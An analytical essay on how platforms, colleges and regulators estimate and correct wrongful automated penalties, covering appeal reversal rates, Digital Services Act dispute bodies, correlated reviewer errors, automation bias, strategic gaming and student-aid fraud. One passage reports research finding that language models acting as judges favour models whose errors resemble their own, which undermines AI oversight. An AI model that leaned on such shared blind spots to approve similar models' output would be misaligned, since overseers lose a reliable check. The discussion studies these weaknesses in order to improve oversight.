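The number of successful appeals includes only the wrongful penalties that someone contested and a reviewer recognised as mistakes. As with YouTube's copyright disputes, a low number can mean that the system rarely errs, or that the people it wrongly penalises rarely appeal or rarely win.

### From reversals to wrongful penalties

Suppose a platform wrongly penalises W people. Each of them appeals with probability a, and an appeal from a wronged person succeeds with probability s. The platform will then reverse about W × a × s penalties. If R is the number of reversals, then:

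W = R / (a × s)

If half of the wronged people appeal and 80% of those appeals succeed, 400 reversals mean there were 1,000 wrongful penalties. If only 10% appeal and half of those appeals succeed, the same 400 reversals mean there were 8,000.

A company knows R but not a or s, because it doesn't know which of the people who didn't appeal or lost their appeals were innocent. The formula also assumes that every reversal corrected a mistake. A reviewer who is lenient or believes a false story may let a violator back in, and such reversals make the estimate too high. Where the rules allow no ordinary appeal, as with the 178 papers that NeurIPS rejected outright, the number of reversals doesn't indicate the number of errors.

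### Anthropic's bans

Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and overturned 42,000 bans. In the second half of 2025, it received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans.

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Appeals as a share of bans | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| Bans overturned | 1,700 | 42,000 |
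| Reversals as a share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Reversals as a share of bans | 0.12% | 0.37% |

The published 2026 figures are equally consistent with very different numbers of wrongful bans, depending on how many wrongly banned users appealed. If half of them appealed and 80% of those appeals succeeded, Anthropic wrongly banned 42,000 / (0.5 × 0.8) = 105,000 accounts, or 0.9% of the total. If only one in 20 appealed, with the same success rate, it wrongly banned 1.05 million, or 9.2%.

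Wrongly banned users probably appeal at least as often as violators do, which gives a rough upper limit on wrongful bans. At least 3.5% of wrongly banned users would then have appealed. If all their appeals succeeded, Anthropic wrongly banned at most 1.2 million accounts, or 10.6% of the total, the same percentage as the reversal rate. A reversal rate therefore equals the share of bans that were wrongful only if innocent and guilty users appeal equally often and reviewers reinstate every innocent user who appeals and nobody else. If reviewers recognised only half of the innocent users who appealed, the limit would double to about 21%.

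Anthropic doesn't break down its totals by the rule broken, the kind of account or the method of detection. It also doesn't state alongside them whether people or software decide the appeals. The kind of account matters because proxy services open accounts by the thousand and may not bother to appeal when they lose one. Suppose proxy services held 10 million of the 11.4 million banned accounts and appealed none of the bans. All 398,000 appeals would then have come from the other 1.4 million account holders, 28% of whom appealed. If 105,000 of their bans were wrongful, the error rate for ordinary users would be 7.5%, about eight times the rate for all bans.

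The change between the two halves is also hard to interpret. Bans and appeals both grew about eightfold, while reversals grew 25-fold. If wronged users were as likely to appeal and to win as before, the share of bans that were wrongful tripled. But that share may have stayed the same while reviewers got better at recognising innocent users. An increase in s from about 25% to 80% would explain the whole change. A single large mistake that Anthropic corrected through appeals could have had a similar effect.

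If the reviewers improved, 2025 was the worse period for innocent users, even though its reversal rate looks better. If half of wrongly banned users appealed and a quarter of those appeals succeeded, 88% would have stayed banned in 2025, compared with 60% in 2026. A company that treats a low reversal rate as a sign of accuracy can reward its appeals staff for rejecting good appeals.

Reviewing a random sample of bans afresh would avoid having to guess how many people appeal. Meta already does this for removed posts. The method still depends on good reviewers, and Meta acknowledges that the people who label its samples sometimes make mistakes.

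### Appeal rights under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, sets out an appeal procedure for users of online platforms. Under Article 17, a platform that removes a post, makes it less visible or suspends an account must give the user reasons, including the facts and the law or rule on which it based the decision and any use of automation in making it. The platform must also tell the user how to challenge the decision.

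The user then has at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. Article 20 requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on these complaints and forbids platforms from making them solely by automated means. Under Article 21, the user can take the dispute to a certified outside body and can still go to court.

Article 17 exempts deceptive high-volume commercial content, so platforms don't have to give reasons to every spam bot. The exception is sensible, but it depends on the platform classifying the content correctly. If the software misclassifies someone's honest posts as bulk spam, that person may get no reasons and would then find it harder to write a good complaint.

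The ban on solely automated decisions still allows software to sort complaints, recommend an outcome and draft the reply, as long as a person plays some real part. The Act doesn't set a minimum time for a review or require the reviewer to form an opinion before seeing the software's recommendation.

*Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) summarises European Commission figures showing that users have contested 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' internal complaint systems, and that platforms reversed about 30% of them, or nearly 50 million. Users choose which decisions to contest, so this doesn't mean that 30% of all moderation decisions were wrong. Still, internal complaints correct far more errors than any outside body does. Pingen reports that in the same period outside bodies reviewed just over 1,800 cases involving major platforms such as Facebook, Instagram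 and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved.

The outside bodies' own reports contain much larger numbers for later or longer periods, but they count some disputes as decided even though nobody reviewed the disputed content.

### Outside review without the evidence

Appeals Centre Europe, based in Dublin, is one of the largest of these bodies. It accepts disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest, and users pay nothing. When it accepts a case, it asks the platform for the disputed content and checks whether the platform followed its own rules. If the platform doesn't send the content within 30 days, the centre may issue a default decision in the user's favour.

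Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* separates the two kinds of decision:

| Outcome | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Overturned the platform after reviewing the content | 1,714 |
| Upheld the platform after reviewing the content | 1,193 |
| Default decision for the user, no content supplied | 7,378 |

The centre disagreed with the platform in 59% of the 2,907 cases it reviewed. With default decisions included, users won 88% of the time, but that figure mostly measures how often platforms failed to send the content.

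Even the 59% is not a rate of wrongful penalties, because most of the reviewed cases came from people who wanted a platform to remove someone else's post. The centre sided with the user in 63% of those cases. When a platform had removed the user's own content, it sided with the user in 52% of nearly 600 reviewed cases. For suspended accounts, it did so in 35% of fewer than 150 cases.

Account suspensions are the centre's most common type of dispute and the one it can do least about. It received more than 5,000 eligible requests to review a suspension, but platforms supplied the content in fewer than 3% of them. Meta did so in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 cases. The 35% is weak evidence about the other suspensions, because platforms may have sent the content mainly when it was easy to find or when they were confident of winning.

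Appeals Centre Europe describes the platforms as "unable or unwilling" to help. Some told the centre they couldn't find the content, and others sent only the user's profile text. Part of the problem may be that the centre asks for the last post that supposedly broke the rules, when most of the suspended users were accused of breaking rules about accounts, not particular posts. If a platform banned someone because their payment details and login times resembled those of a bot network, no single post can show whether the ban was justified. To review it properly, the centre would need to know how the accounts were connected, which platforms are reluctant to reveal even to the user.

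The centre's remit also excludes some of the people who most need an outside review. It can't take cases about hacked accounts, impersonation or child sexual abuse material. If a hacker takes over a user's account and posts abuse images from it, the user can get neither a review nor a default decision.

#### Decisions that platforms can ignore

The DSA requires platforms to engage in good faith with outside dispute settlement bodies, but these bodies' decisions aren't binding. A suspended user who wins by default may therefore still not get their account back. YouTube's Content ID has a much stronger default, because a copyright claim lapses when the claimant doesn't respond.

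Platforms differ widely in how often they follow an outside body's recommendations. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* on cases handled by User Rights, one such body in Berlin. TikTok ended up treating the content as User Rights recommended nearly 90% of the time, while Meta's platforms did so about 13% of the time. Complainants got what they wanted in 69% of cases against TikTok and in fewer than 7% against Meta. Some of the writers work for User Rights and the others for a company that sells moderation tools, so they have an interest in the system's growth. But the same body measured both companies, and the gap between them is too large for that interest to explain.

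A platform can also reverse its decision before the outside body rules. User Rights sends the complainant's explanation to the platform at the start and invites it to reconsider, and 35.8% of completed cases ended with the platform reversing its decision. The share was more than half at one platform and around 2% at another. This probably takes less work than any other kind of correction, because the platform looks at the case again with new information and nobody has to write a ruling.

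Platforms have one legitimate complaint, which is about how Appeals Centre Europe is funded. According to RTÉ's *Increase in complaints to Dublin-based social media appeals body*, the centre started with a one-time grant from the trust behind Meta's Oversight Board and now relies on fees that social media companies pay for each case. It therefore gains from attracting more users, and a reputation for siding with them would help. Nothing published shows that this affects its decisions, and it upheld about two-thirds of the suspensions it could review. A platform that suspects bias could test for it by sending the centre the content and publishing its reasons when it disagrees with a ruling.

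### Who decides appeals at Meta

Outside bodies matter more if a platform's internal appeals are weak, and many users believe Meta's are. In March 2026, Meta announced that it would rely less on outside contractors and use more advanced AI for much of its content enforcement over the next few years (Meta, 2026). It also expanded an AI support assistant that helps users find out why a post was removed and how to appeal. In early tests, Meta's AI caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams did, with a mistake rate more than 60% lower.

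In its announcement that month, Meta promised that people would "continue to play a key role" in critical decisions such as appeals against account bans. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), published the same month, is more definite and lists "making the final decision on appeals of account disablement" among the jobs of its expert teams.

Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business from Portugal through accounts with nearly a million followers. Meta flagged the accounts for deletion over alleged fraud and deception, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s AI is deleting accounts* (2026), which draws on reporting by The New York Times. Hanson appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her she couldn't request another review. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a human review appeals.

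Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost a 20-year-old Facebook profile and her Instagram accounts in September. Meta closed her case within minutes of her appeal and told her she couldn't appeal again, according to SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), which summarises reports by The Canadian Press and CBC News. She never learned which rule her Facebook account had supposedly broken, and only chatbots answered her.

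A week is long enough for a person to have read Hanson's appeal. Ault's appeal was rejected within minutes, so a person could have glanced at it at most, or software rejected it before anyone saw it. Meta's statement could still be literally true if a person approves the software's recommendation in a few seconds. To show that human review is more than a formality, Meta would have to publish how long its reviewers spend on a case and how often they disagree with the software's recommendation.

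Meta disputes that AI is to blame. According to The Next Web, a spokesman said that the new AI tools find 10% more violations than human reviewers and make 13% fewer mistakes, and that older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper had asked about. If so, those five bans aren't good evidence about the newer AI. But Meta's reply doesn't address the complaint about appeals, which failed regardless of which tool had imposed the ban.

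The claimed improvement is also modest. Suppose human staff took 900 correct enforcement actions and 100 mistaken ones. If "mistakes" means wrongful actions, the new tools would take 990 correct actions and 87 mistaken ones. About 8% of the actions would still be wrong, down from 10%, so users would need working appeals nearly as much as before.

### The Oversight Board's first account case

The Oversight Board is a panel that Meta set up to review its moderation decisions. Until 2026 it could rule only on individual pieces of content. *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (June 2026) was the board's first ruling on a permanent ban.

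The Board agreed that Meta was right to ban an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers who had posted pictures of a female journalist with a bullseye over her face. But Meta had reviewed the threats only after the journalist complained to employees she knew, which most people could not have done. The delay left her at risk for a long time. Being unable to reach a human at Meta therefore also harms the victims of real violations.

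The Board received more than 750 public comments, largely from users who didn't understand why Meta had banned them or believed that the reason was wrong. Many said that Meta had falsely accused them of posting child sexual exploitation content. Others had lost accounts that strangers had broken into. Commenters also complained that Meta had denied their appeals within moments. The comments show that the same kinds of complaint recur in many places. However, the Board calls them anecdotal, and people with a grievance were the most likely to write in, so the comments can't show how common wrongful bans are.

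The Oversight Board also found contradictions in Meta's published rules. One page stated that a user could face a 30-day posting restriction after five strikes, and another said ten. On Instagram, Meta doesn't suspend accounts temporarily. Before a permanent ban, it only stops them from broadcasting live, a feature open only to users with more than 1,000 followers. A user with fewer followers may therefore feel no penalty until losing the account.

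This gap makes wrongful bans more harmful than they need to be. Since the evidence required for a penalty should depend on how much harm a mistake would do, a platform should be nearly certain before it imposes a permanent ban, but it can act on weaker evidence if the penalty is temporary. The Board suggests making accounts read-only for a set period so that users can't post. Meta could do the same while an appeal is pending. This would keep a suspected scammer from contacting new victims and let an innocent user keep access to old photos and messages.

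The Board considers an appeal ineffective if it runs the same case "through the same automated process" with the same inputs. It wants users to be able to give written reasons and companies to prioritise human review in borderline cases. It considers this most important for violations that lead to a ban after a single offence, because one software error can then make someone lose their account. It expects that AI could make reviews more accurate by taking the user's explanation into account, and doesn't object to AI as such.

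The ruling has little force so far. Because it was a pilot, the Board set out principles but made no formal recommendations. Board member Michael McConnell explains in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* that the Board still has no mandate to accept account cases, although users constantly ask it for help. Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook’s AI* (2026) reports that Meta said it would respond in two months.

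Meta has since referred another case to the Board, about an Instagram account with Romanian fascist leaders in its profile picture and a racial slur in its name. According to the Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026), a human reviewer made the decision and the user never appealed. In the June case, too, Meta's internal experts had reviewed the account. Most of the commenters complained about bans that software imposed and appeals that software seemed to reject, and neither case tests this. The Board could learn much more from a random sample of rejected appeals than from cases Meta picks.

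### When the second reviewer makes the same mistake

The Board's objection to repeating the same process has a statistical basis. An appeal helps an innocent person only if the second reviewer correctly decides a case that the first got wrong. The second reviewer's average accuracy isn't enough to predict how often this happens, because every appeal from an innocent user is a case the first reviewer misjudged.

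Suppose two reviewers each wrongly flag a fraction p of innocent users. Let ρ be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both reviewers err on exactly the same users. When the first reviewer has wrongly flagged someone, the chance that the second does the same is:

p + ρ × (1 − p)

Suppose the first reviewer screens 100,000 innocent users and wrongly bans 1% of them, or 1,000 people. All 1,000 appeal to a second reviewer that also has a 1% false-positive rate.

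| Correlation between errors | Bans reversed | Innocent users still banned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 990 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 693 | 307 |
| 0.6 | 396 | 604 |
| 1 | 0 | 1,000 |

The second reviewer clears 99% of innocent users in every row, so testing it on ordinary accounts would give the same excellent result each time. But its accuracy on appeals from innocent users who were wrongly flagged ranges from nearly perfect to useless.

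A less accurate reviewer can therefore be better for appeals. One that wrongly flags 10% of innocent users, but errs independently of the first, would leave 100 innocent people banned, compared with 604 for the more accurate reviewer with a correlation of 0.6. The platform would also have to check how many violators each reviewer lets back in, because a reviewer could leave no innocent user banned by reversing every ban.

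Correlated errors also make the estimate of wrongful penalties unreliable, because they lower the chance that a justified appeal succeeds. In the last row of the table, the platform would record no reversals, so all its bans would appear correct.

#### Errors that language models share

Using a different company's model for appeals may help less than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Elliot Kim, Avi Garg, Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg, compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company had more correlated errors, but the errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even across companies.

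The 60% figure can't be used directly in the formula above, because it measures how often two models agree when both are wrong, while the formula requires the chance that the second model is wrong when the first is. The tests also used exam questions and a job-applicant screening task, not account bans, and the models are now more than a year old. The finding still gives platforms good reason to measure how much two models' errors overlap before relying on one to check the other.

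In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel and colleagues also found that language models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. An appeals model might likewise favour upholding a ban because it would have made the same decision for the same reasons.

Detectors that use different methods can make nearly independent errors. Visokay and colleagues found this when they tested a trained classifier and a perplexity-based detector on old web pages. A platform that wants an automated second opinion should therefore look for a system that uses different evidence from the first, then test both systems on users it knows to be innocent.

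New evidence can help even when the reviewer stays the same. Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had seized them, according to The Next Web. If the hackers posted such material, even a good reviewer who looked only at the posts would confirm the violation again. Login records showing a new device and a changed password would be evidence that someone else had posted it. Rodney sent identity documents, but nothing worked until The New York Times intervened.

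Some errors have a single cause that no individual appeal will reveal. During the bug that raised false positives at Meta in late 2025, a reviewer working with the same faulty system could have rejected every affected user's appeal. Once a company finds a bug like this, it should reverse all the penalties the bug caused, including those of users who lost their appeals or never appealed.

#### People who defer to the software

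Having a person decide appeals reduces correlated errors only if that person judges each case independently. People can follow a machine's advice too readily, a tendency researchers call automation bias. In 2012 Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt reviewed research on it, mostly from medicine, and estimated that wrong advice from decision-support software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%.

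A later experiment found a much larger effect. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade breast scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The radiologists graded about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was correct, but when it was wrong, the least experienced were right only 20% of the time and the most experienced 45%. Moderators judge different material, but they often have less training than a radiologist and less time for each case.

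Even moderate deference to the software can cancel much of the benefit of human review. Suppose a moderator working alone would wrongly uphold 10% of wrongful bans, but accepts the software's verdict in half of all cases. She upholds all the wrongful bans in that half and 10% of those in the other half, or 55% overall. Out of 1,000 wrongly banned people who appeal, 550 stay banned instead of 100. Michigan's unemployment agency later reversed 44% even of the fraud findings in which staff had taken part.

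The platform can reduce this effect by hiding the software's score until the moderator has recorded a decision. It can also mix in appeals from accounts it knows to be innocent. If these test cases are as hard as the real ones, the share that moderators reinstate would give a direct estimate of s, the missing figure in the formula for wrongful penalties.

### Written appeals and the cost of reading them

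Asking users for written reasons gives the second reviewer something new to consider, but violators can use language models to write them. An operator with thousands of banned accounts could file a different, plausible appeal for each one. The DSA lets platforms, after a warning, stop processing complaints from someone who repeatedly files plainly unfounded ones. That rule works much less well against an operator using thousands of names than against one persistent complainant.

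A wave of generated appeals would make reversal rates even harder to interpret. If violators had sent Anthropic another 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and lost them all, the reversal rate would have fallen from 10.6% to 5.3%, with no change in the number of wrongful bans or corrections.

Platforms could nevertheless afford to have a person review every account appeal at present volumes. At ten minutes each, Anthropic's 398,000 appeals would take about 66,000 hours, or about 75 full-time reviewers for half a year. At the same rate, the 165 million contested decisions in the EU would have taken about 7,600 reviewers two years, across all the platforms involved. Most of those complaints probably concerned a single post, so platforms could reserve the longer reviews for people who stand to lose an account. If generated appeals multiplied Anthropic's queue by ten, Anthropic would need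 about 750 reviewers or a quick way to recognise appeals from the same operator.

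## How violators adapt and who bears the cost

Violators adapt to detection once they know or can guess what a system looks for, just as an operator can adapt to the appeals procedure by filing a different generated appeal for every banned account. Innocent people usually change nothing, because they don't expect to be accused. A rule can therefore stop catching violators and still flag as many innocent people as before.

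### When a disguise pays for itself

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models how people adapt to a rule as a game with two moves. An institution publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and each person then decides whether to change the features that the rule uses. The paper's example is a school that favours children from homes with many books, because the number of books predicts success at school. Parents who learn of the rule can buy books to improve their child's chances, even if nobody reads them.

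Let G be the gain from acceptance and c(x, y) the cost of changing one's features from x to y. Someone whom the rule would reject finds the cheapest y that it accepts, and makes the change if:

c(x, y) < G

Suppose that 1,000 fake and 10,000 genuine students apply to a college. Its software gives each application a suspicion score from 0 to 100, and the college rejects those that score above 50. Without disguise, 900 of the fakes would score 80 and the other 100 would score 95. A fake that gets through earns its operator $1,000, and disguising it costs $20 for each point off its score. Lowering a score to 50 costs $600 from 80 and $900 from 95. Both are less than $1,000, so the operators disguise all the fakes, and all 1,000 fakes get through.

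The college then lowers the threshold to 40. Disguising a fake now costs $800, or $1,100 for the 100 most conspicuous, so only those 100 are no longer worth disguising. Among the genuine applicants, who don't know about the scores, 100 score above 50 and 400 score above 40.

| | Threshold of 50 | Threshold of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes rejected if operators don't adapt | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Fakes rejected if operators adapt | 0 | 100 |
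| Genuine applicants rejected | 100 | 400 |
| Precision if operators don't adapt | 91% | 71% |
| Precision if operators adapt | 0% | 20% |

The stricter threshold catches 100 more fakes but also rejects 300 more genuine applicants. The college could not have foreseen this from a test on old applications, because the test would have shown perfect recall at both thresholds.

Making the disguise more expensive works better. If each point cost $40, getting from 80 to 50 would cost $1,200, and the college could keep the threshold at 50, catch every fake and reject only 100 genuine applicants. Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on review spam from a Brazilian social network, where some features are hard for a spammer to give up. For instance, a spammer who removes a link to malware defeats the purpose of the message. Their classifier beat a standard one even when spammers adapted only a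 little.

The college could also reduce the gain. If it paid the $1,000 in four instalments and usually caught fakes before the second, a fake would usually earn only $250 and no disguise would be worth buying. City College of San Francisco did something similar, Mai reports in *CCSF and State Officials Block Over 25,000 Fraudulent Enrollments*, an article in the college's student newspaper. Daniel Kelly, a student there, began receiving his federal grant in four payments a semester instead of two. He supports the fight against fraud, but he pays his bills with the grant and found the change a strain.

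In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) used the term "social burden" for the cost that such measures impose on honest people. A rule's social burden is the average cost that a person who deserves acceptance would have to pay to get it. If a wrongly rejected student in the example can clear things up with a $50 trip to campus, the burden is 50 cents per genuine applicant at the threshold of 50 and $2 at the threshold of 40. Milli and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of cost functions, any rule that is more accurate against gaming than the ordinary rule also imposes a higher social burden. They also showed that the burden can fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups. A student who has a car and a passport may pay $50, while one who has neither may be unable to clear things up at all. They recommend that institutions weigh the burden against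 accuracy, which will often mean a more lenient threshold than accuracy alone would suggest.

### Rules that change their own data

Adaptation also spoils the data that an institution uses to improve its rule. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study predictions that influence what they predict. They write D(θ) for the distribution of cases that appears after an institution deploys rule θ. The loss that matters, which they call performative risk, is the average loss on those cases:

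PR(θ) = average of loss(Z; θ), for cases Z drawn from D(θ)

An ordinary test measures a rule's loss on cases that appeared under an earlier rule, but the cases can change when the rule does. Institutions usually respond by retraining, which means repeatedly fitting a new rule to the cases the last one produced. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles if the loss function is well behaved and the cases change only mildly when the rule does. Otherwise it may never settle. The rule it settles on is not necessarily the best one, because a different rule might do better on the cases it would produce.

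Suppose 900 fake applications share phone numbers with one another, and 100 genuine students share a number with a relative. A rule that flags shared numbers has a precision of 90%. The people running the fake applications then get separate numbers, so the rule flags only genuine students. Retraining on the new data removes the rule, which makes shared numbers safe for fake applications again, and the cycle can restart. The same 100 students are flagged in every round in which the rule applies.

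The college could treat a shared number as a reason to ask a question that a genuine student can answer in a minute. Keeping it as a ground for rejection would punish only families, but dropping the rule would be a mistake if it was deterring operators.

A similar problem affects the choice of training data. Government Technology reports that two Californian college districts used successful detections from their earlier systems to train a new AI detector. This is a reasonable start, but those examples are the fakes that the old methods could recognise. Fakes that went unnoticed may be labelled as genuine students in the training data.

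### Detectors that decay without evasion

A detector's errors can also change when nobody is trying to evade it. For example, a detector may stop flagging text from authors who switch to a newer language model because it writes better.

Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite the same human-written abstracts using the same instructions, which didn't mention detection. The detector Pangram wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts, but its miss rate for the rewrites ranged from 26.5% in the social sciences to 45.2% in the health sciences.

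The miss rate varied even more by model than by field. Pangram missed 6.5% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 79.8% of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 AI-rewritten abstracts a year and all the authors switch from GPT-5 to Muse-Glimmer. Flags would fall from 935 to about 200, and the editors might conclude that authors had largely stopped using AI.

The misses showed no clear trend with a model's release date. The detectors that Nakajima and Mizuno trained themselves suggest that misses depend more on how much a model's vocabulary differs from its predecessor's. When they trained a detector only on a company's earlier models, it caught at least 85% of the rewrites by 18 of 20 later models, but only 26.6% of GPT-5's and 3.8% of Muse-Glimmer's, the two models whose vocabulary differed most from that of their closest predecessor. A detector trained on Muse-Glimmer's own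 rewrites caught 97.4% of them.

Training detectors on the newest models doesn't solve the problem either, because people keep using old ones. Detectors trained on OpenAI's three latest models in the study caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. A single detector trained on all 23 models flagged just 0.8% of human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Running 23 separate detectors caught nearly all of those but produced the 11.9% false-positive rate mentioned earlier. A journal that adds a detector for each new model will therefore wrongly flag more honest authors.

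Pangram retired the tested version on 30 September 2026, so its miss rates may not apply to the current product. The human abstracts date from 2009 to 2018, so they can't show whether the false-positive rate is rising among people who have picked up phrases from chatbots. Nakajima and Mizuno recommend retesting a detector whenever a new language model comes out, using text from old models as well as the new one. Enforcers should also test it on recent human writing of known origin, since the innocent people they might penalise are writing today.

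### Fake students in California

Fraudsters who target California's 116 community colleges have changed their methods several times. The colleges admit almost anyone who applies, many of their classes are online, and their students can receive federal grants. Fraudsters enrol under false or stolen identities, stay until the aid arrives and then disappear. The California Community Colleges Chancellor's Office notes that humans take a direct part in many of the schemes, although people often call these applicants "bots".

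The office suspected about 20% of applicants of fraud in 2021, 25% in January 2024 and 34% in the latest data that CalMatters (2025) reported. An official told CalMatters that these were "all the ones that are stopped". The figures therefore count detections and would rise if detection improved, even if fraud stayed the same. They also include any genuine applicants whom the colleges wrongly suspected.

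Money lost is a more reliable measure, although it leaves out undiscovered fraud. The first row below comes from EdSource, and the others from Local News Matters.

| Period | Aid reported lost to fraud | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | more than $11 million | about $0.9 million |
| January–May 2025 | more than $13 million | about $2.6 million |
| January–March 2026 | about $1.9 million | about $0.6 million |

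The 2026 figure may grow because colleges can take months to identify a fraud, but reporting delays are unlikely to explain so large a fall. Even at their peak, the losses were below 1% of all aid paid to the colleges' students, according to CalMatters' *California community colleges crack down on fake students stealing financial aid*.

#### What the screening achieved

Most of the colleges now use AI to screen applicants. The most common product is Lightleap, from N2N Services. It looks for connections that staff who check one record at a time would miss, such as a phone number that also appears on an application to another college. It scores people when they apply, register for classes and request aid.

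The losses fell after many colleges adopted such software, but the state also improved the filters on its application portal, colleges checked more identities, and some districts saw fewer attempts. In the Sacramento area, officials suspected 64% of applications in early 2025 and about 12% a year later. A district spokesman said it was hard to attribute the drop to any one measure.

N2N's chief executive estimates that its software has prevented more than $34 million of fraud since summer 2025. The vendor's figure depends on a guess about how much the rejected applicants would have stolen. The US Department of Education claimed that its own identity policy had prevented $171 million of fraud in California. N2N's chief executive said there was no basis for that number, and a state official said the policy had made no difference because most colleges were already doing what it required.

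The colleges' own estimates of recall are also uncertain. The president of Golden West College thinks the software has eliminated 96% of the fraud there. Lecturers who used to find 10 to 15 fake students now find two or three at most. That is a big improvement, but these counts include only the fakes that lecturers notice, and they may never notice a fake student who hands in competent AI-generated coursework.

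Fraudsters have moved towards better disguises. Many applications to the Los Angeles colleges now carry the names, birth dates and addresses of real people, though administrators long assumed that most attempts came from bots. Some fraudsters behave like ordinary students for months before they take the money. The EDU Ledger's *Operation Ghostbusters* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Justice Department indicted five people over an international scheme that allegedly combined stolen identities with automated coursework to take more than $200 million in student aid. The model of Hardt and colleagues would predict this shift when screening makes crude fakes unprofitable. However, nobody has published figures on how many fake applications in California use real identities, so the evidence for the shift comes mainly from officials' experience.

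Fraud that gets past the screening harms real students as well as the budget. At City College of San Francisco, staff removed 30 fake students from a class of 70 that had a long waiting list. Kelly started one course two weeks late because fakes had filled the places. A district near San Diego moved some online classes to campus in response to a suspected fraud ring (O'Connor and McWhinney, *Enrollment ‘Fraud Ring’ Forces Some Grossmont-Cuyamaca Online Classes to In-Person Instruction*, November 2026). Fraudsters abroad can't attend those classes, but some students with jobs or small children may not be able to either.

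#### How many real students the colleges flag

According to an official who helped develop Lightleap, the two colleges of the Foothill-De Anza district dropped about 1,000 suspected fake students when they began using its first version, and heard from no one who claimed to be genuine. This is some evidence of accuracy, because a student who loses a place in a class has a strong reason to complain. It is weaker evidence about new applicants, who might not know why the college rejected them and could apply elsewhere.

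City College of San Francisco is one of the few places with a published error rate. Mai reports that better filtering cut the share of legitimate students who were flagged from 3% to 1%, but doesn't explain how the college measured it.

Mai's *City College Strengthens Defense Against 'Ghost Students'* reports that in autumn 2025 the college flagged 2,459 of 28,058 students but confirmed only 112 of them as cases of financial aid fraud. Some of the other 2,347 may also have been fraudulent. The college stopped flagged students before they received any aid, and it may never have investigated those who vanished after being asked for identification.

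The false-positive rate gives a better estimate. If all 25,599 unflagged students were genuine, then at a rate of 1% the college would have wrongly flagged about 260 students, or roughly one in ten of those it flagged. At the earlier rate of 3%, the number would have been about 790, or roughly one in three. Both estimates assume that the college measured its rate on students like these.

A wrong flag does little harm if the student can correct it in time. The college drops students it suspects are fake, and they now have three days to prove their identity instead of seven. Administrators credit the change with keeping fake students out of places that real students need. But the shorter deadline hurts real students who are ill or don't check their college email for a few days. The college could get most of the benefit by releasing the place after three days and guaranteeing the next free one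 to any real student who responds late.

The vendors' figures do not show whether the fraud tools can deny admission to legitimate students. *California Community Colleges*, the California State Auditor's plan for an audit that the state legislature approved in 2025, covers that question and how those students can prove who they are.

### When the penalty reaches the victim

When someone commits fraud with a stolen identity, as with a stolen API key, the software can correctly detect the fraud but attribute it to the victim. A more accurate detector can't remove this kind of error.

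When a police officer came to her door, Heather Brady of San Francisco learned that someone had applied to colleges in Arizona in her name. She then found that another person had received a loan of over $9,000 in her name for courses at a Californian college, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Local News Matters reports that debt collectors have pursued other victims for unpaid tuition at a college they never attended. Thieves also take over real students' accounts. City College's police received about 30 calls in one semester about aid fraud and stolen accounts, and some callers could not enrol in their own classes.

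Ordinary due process can fail victims of identity theft at every step. A college sends its notice to the email address on the account, which may be the thief's. If the thief doesn't answer, the college can mistake the silence for an admission by the victim. If the thief appeals with stolen documents, the college may give the account back to the thief. The victim may not learn of the case until months later, after the deadline for an appeal.

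Sharing information between colleges can increase the harm. Once the AI system detects a suspect at one college, it can flag the same person's applications at others. This is useful against a fraud ring, but if the shared record is a name or Social Security number, a victim of identity theft may face suspicion at every college in the state. A musician whom Deezer wrongly tags may suffer on other services for the same reason.

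An enforcer can reduce these errors by flagging what the thief controls, such as the device, the bank account and the particular application, and treating the named person as a possible victim. It can freeze payments without recording misconduct against anyone. It should also send notices to contact details that predate the suspicious activity. A victim should have to prove the theft only once. Every institution that received the warning should then receive the correction, and any debt should be cancelled without a separate application to each lender and college. The appeal period should start when the person learns of the penalty.

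### Identity checks and the people they exclude

Checking identities makes each fake harder to create, and the example above suggests this is better than tightening a threshold. But it also burdens everyone who has to pass the check.

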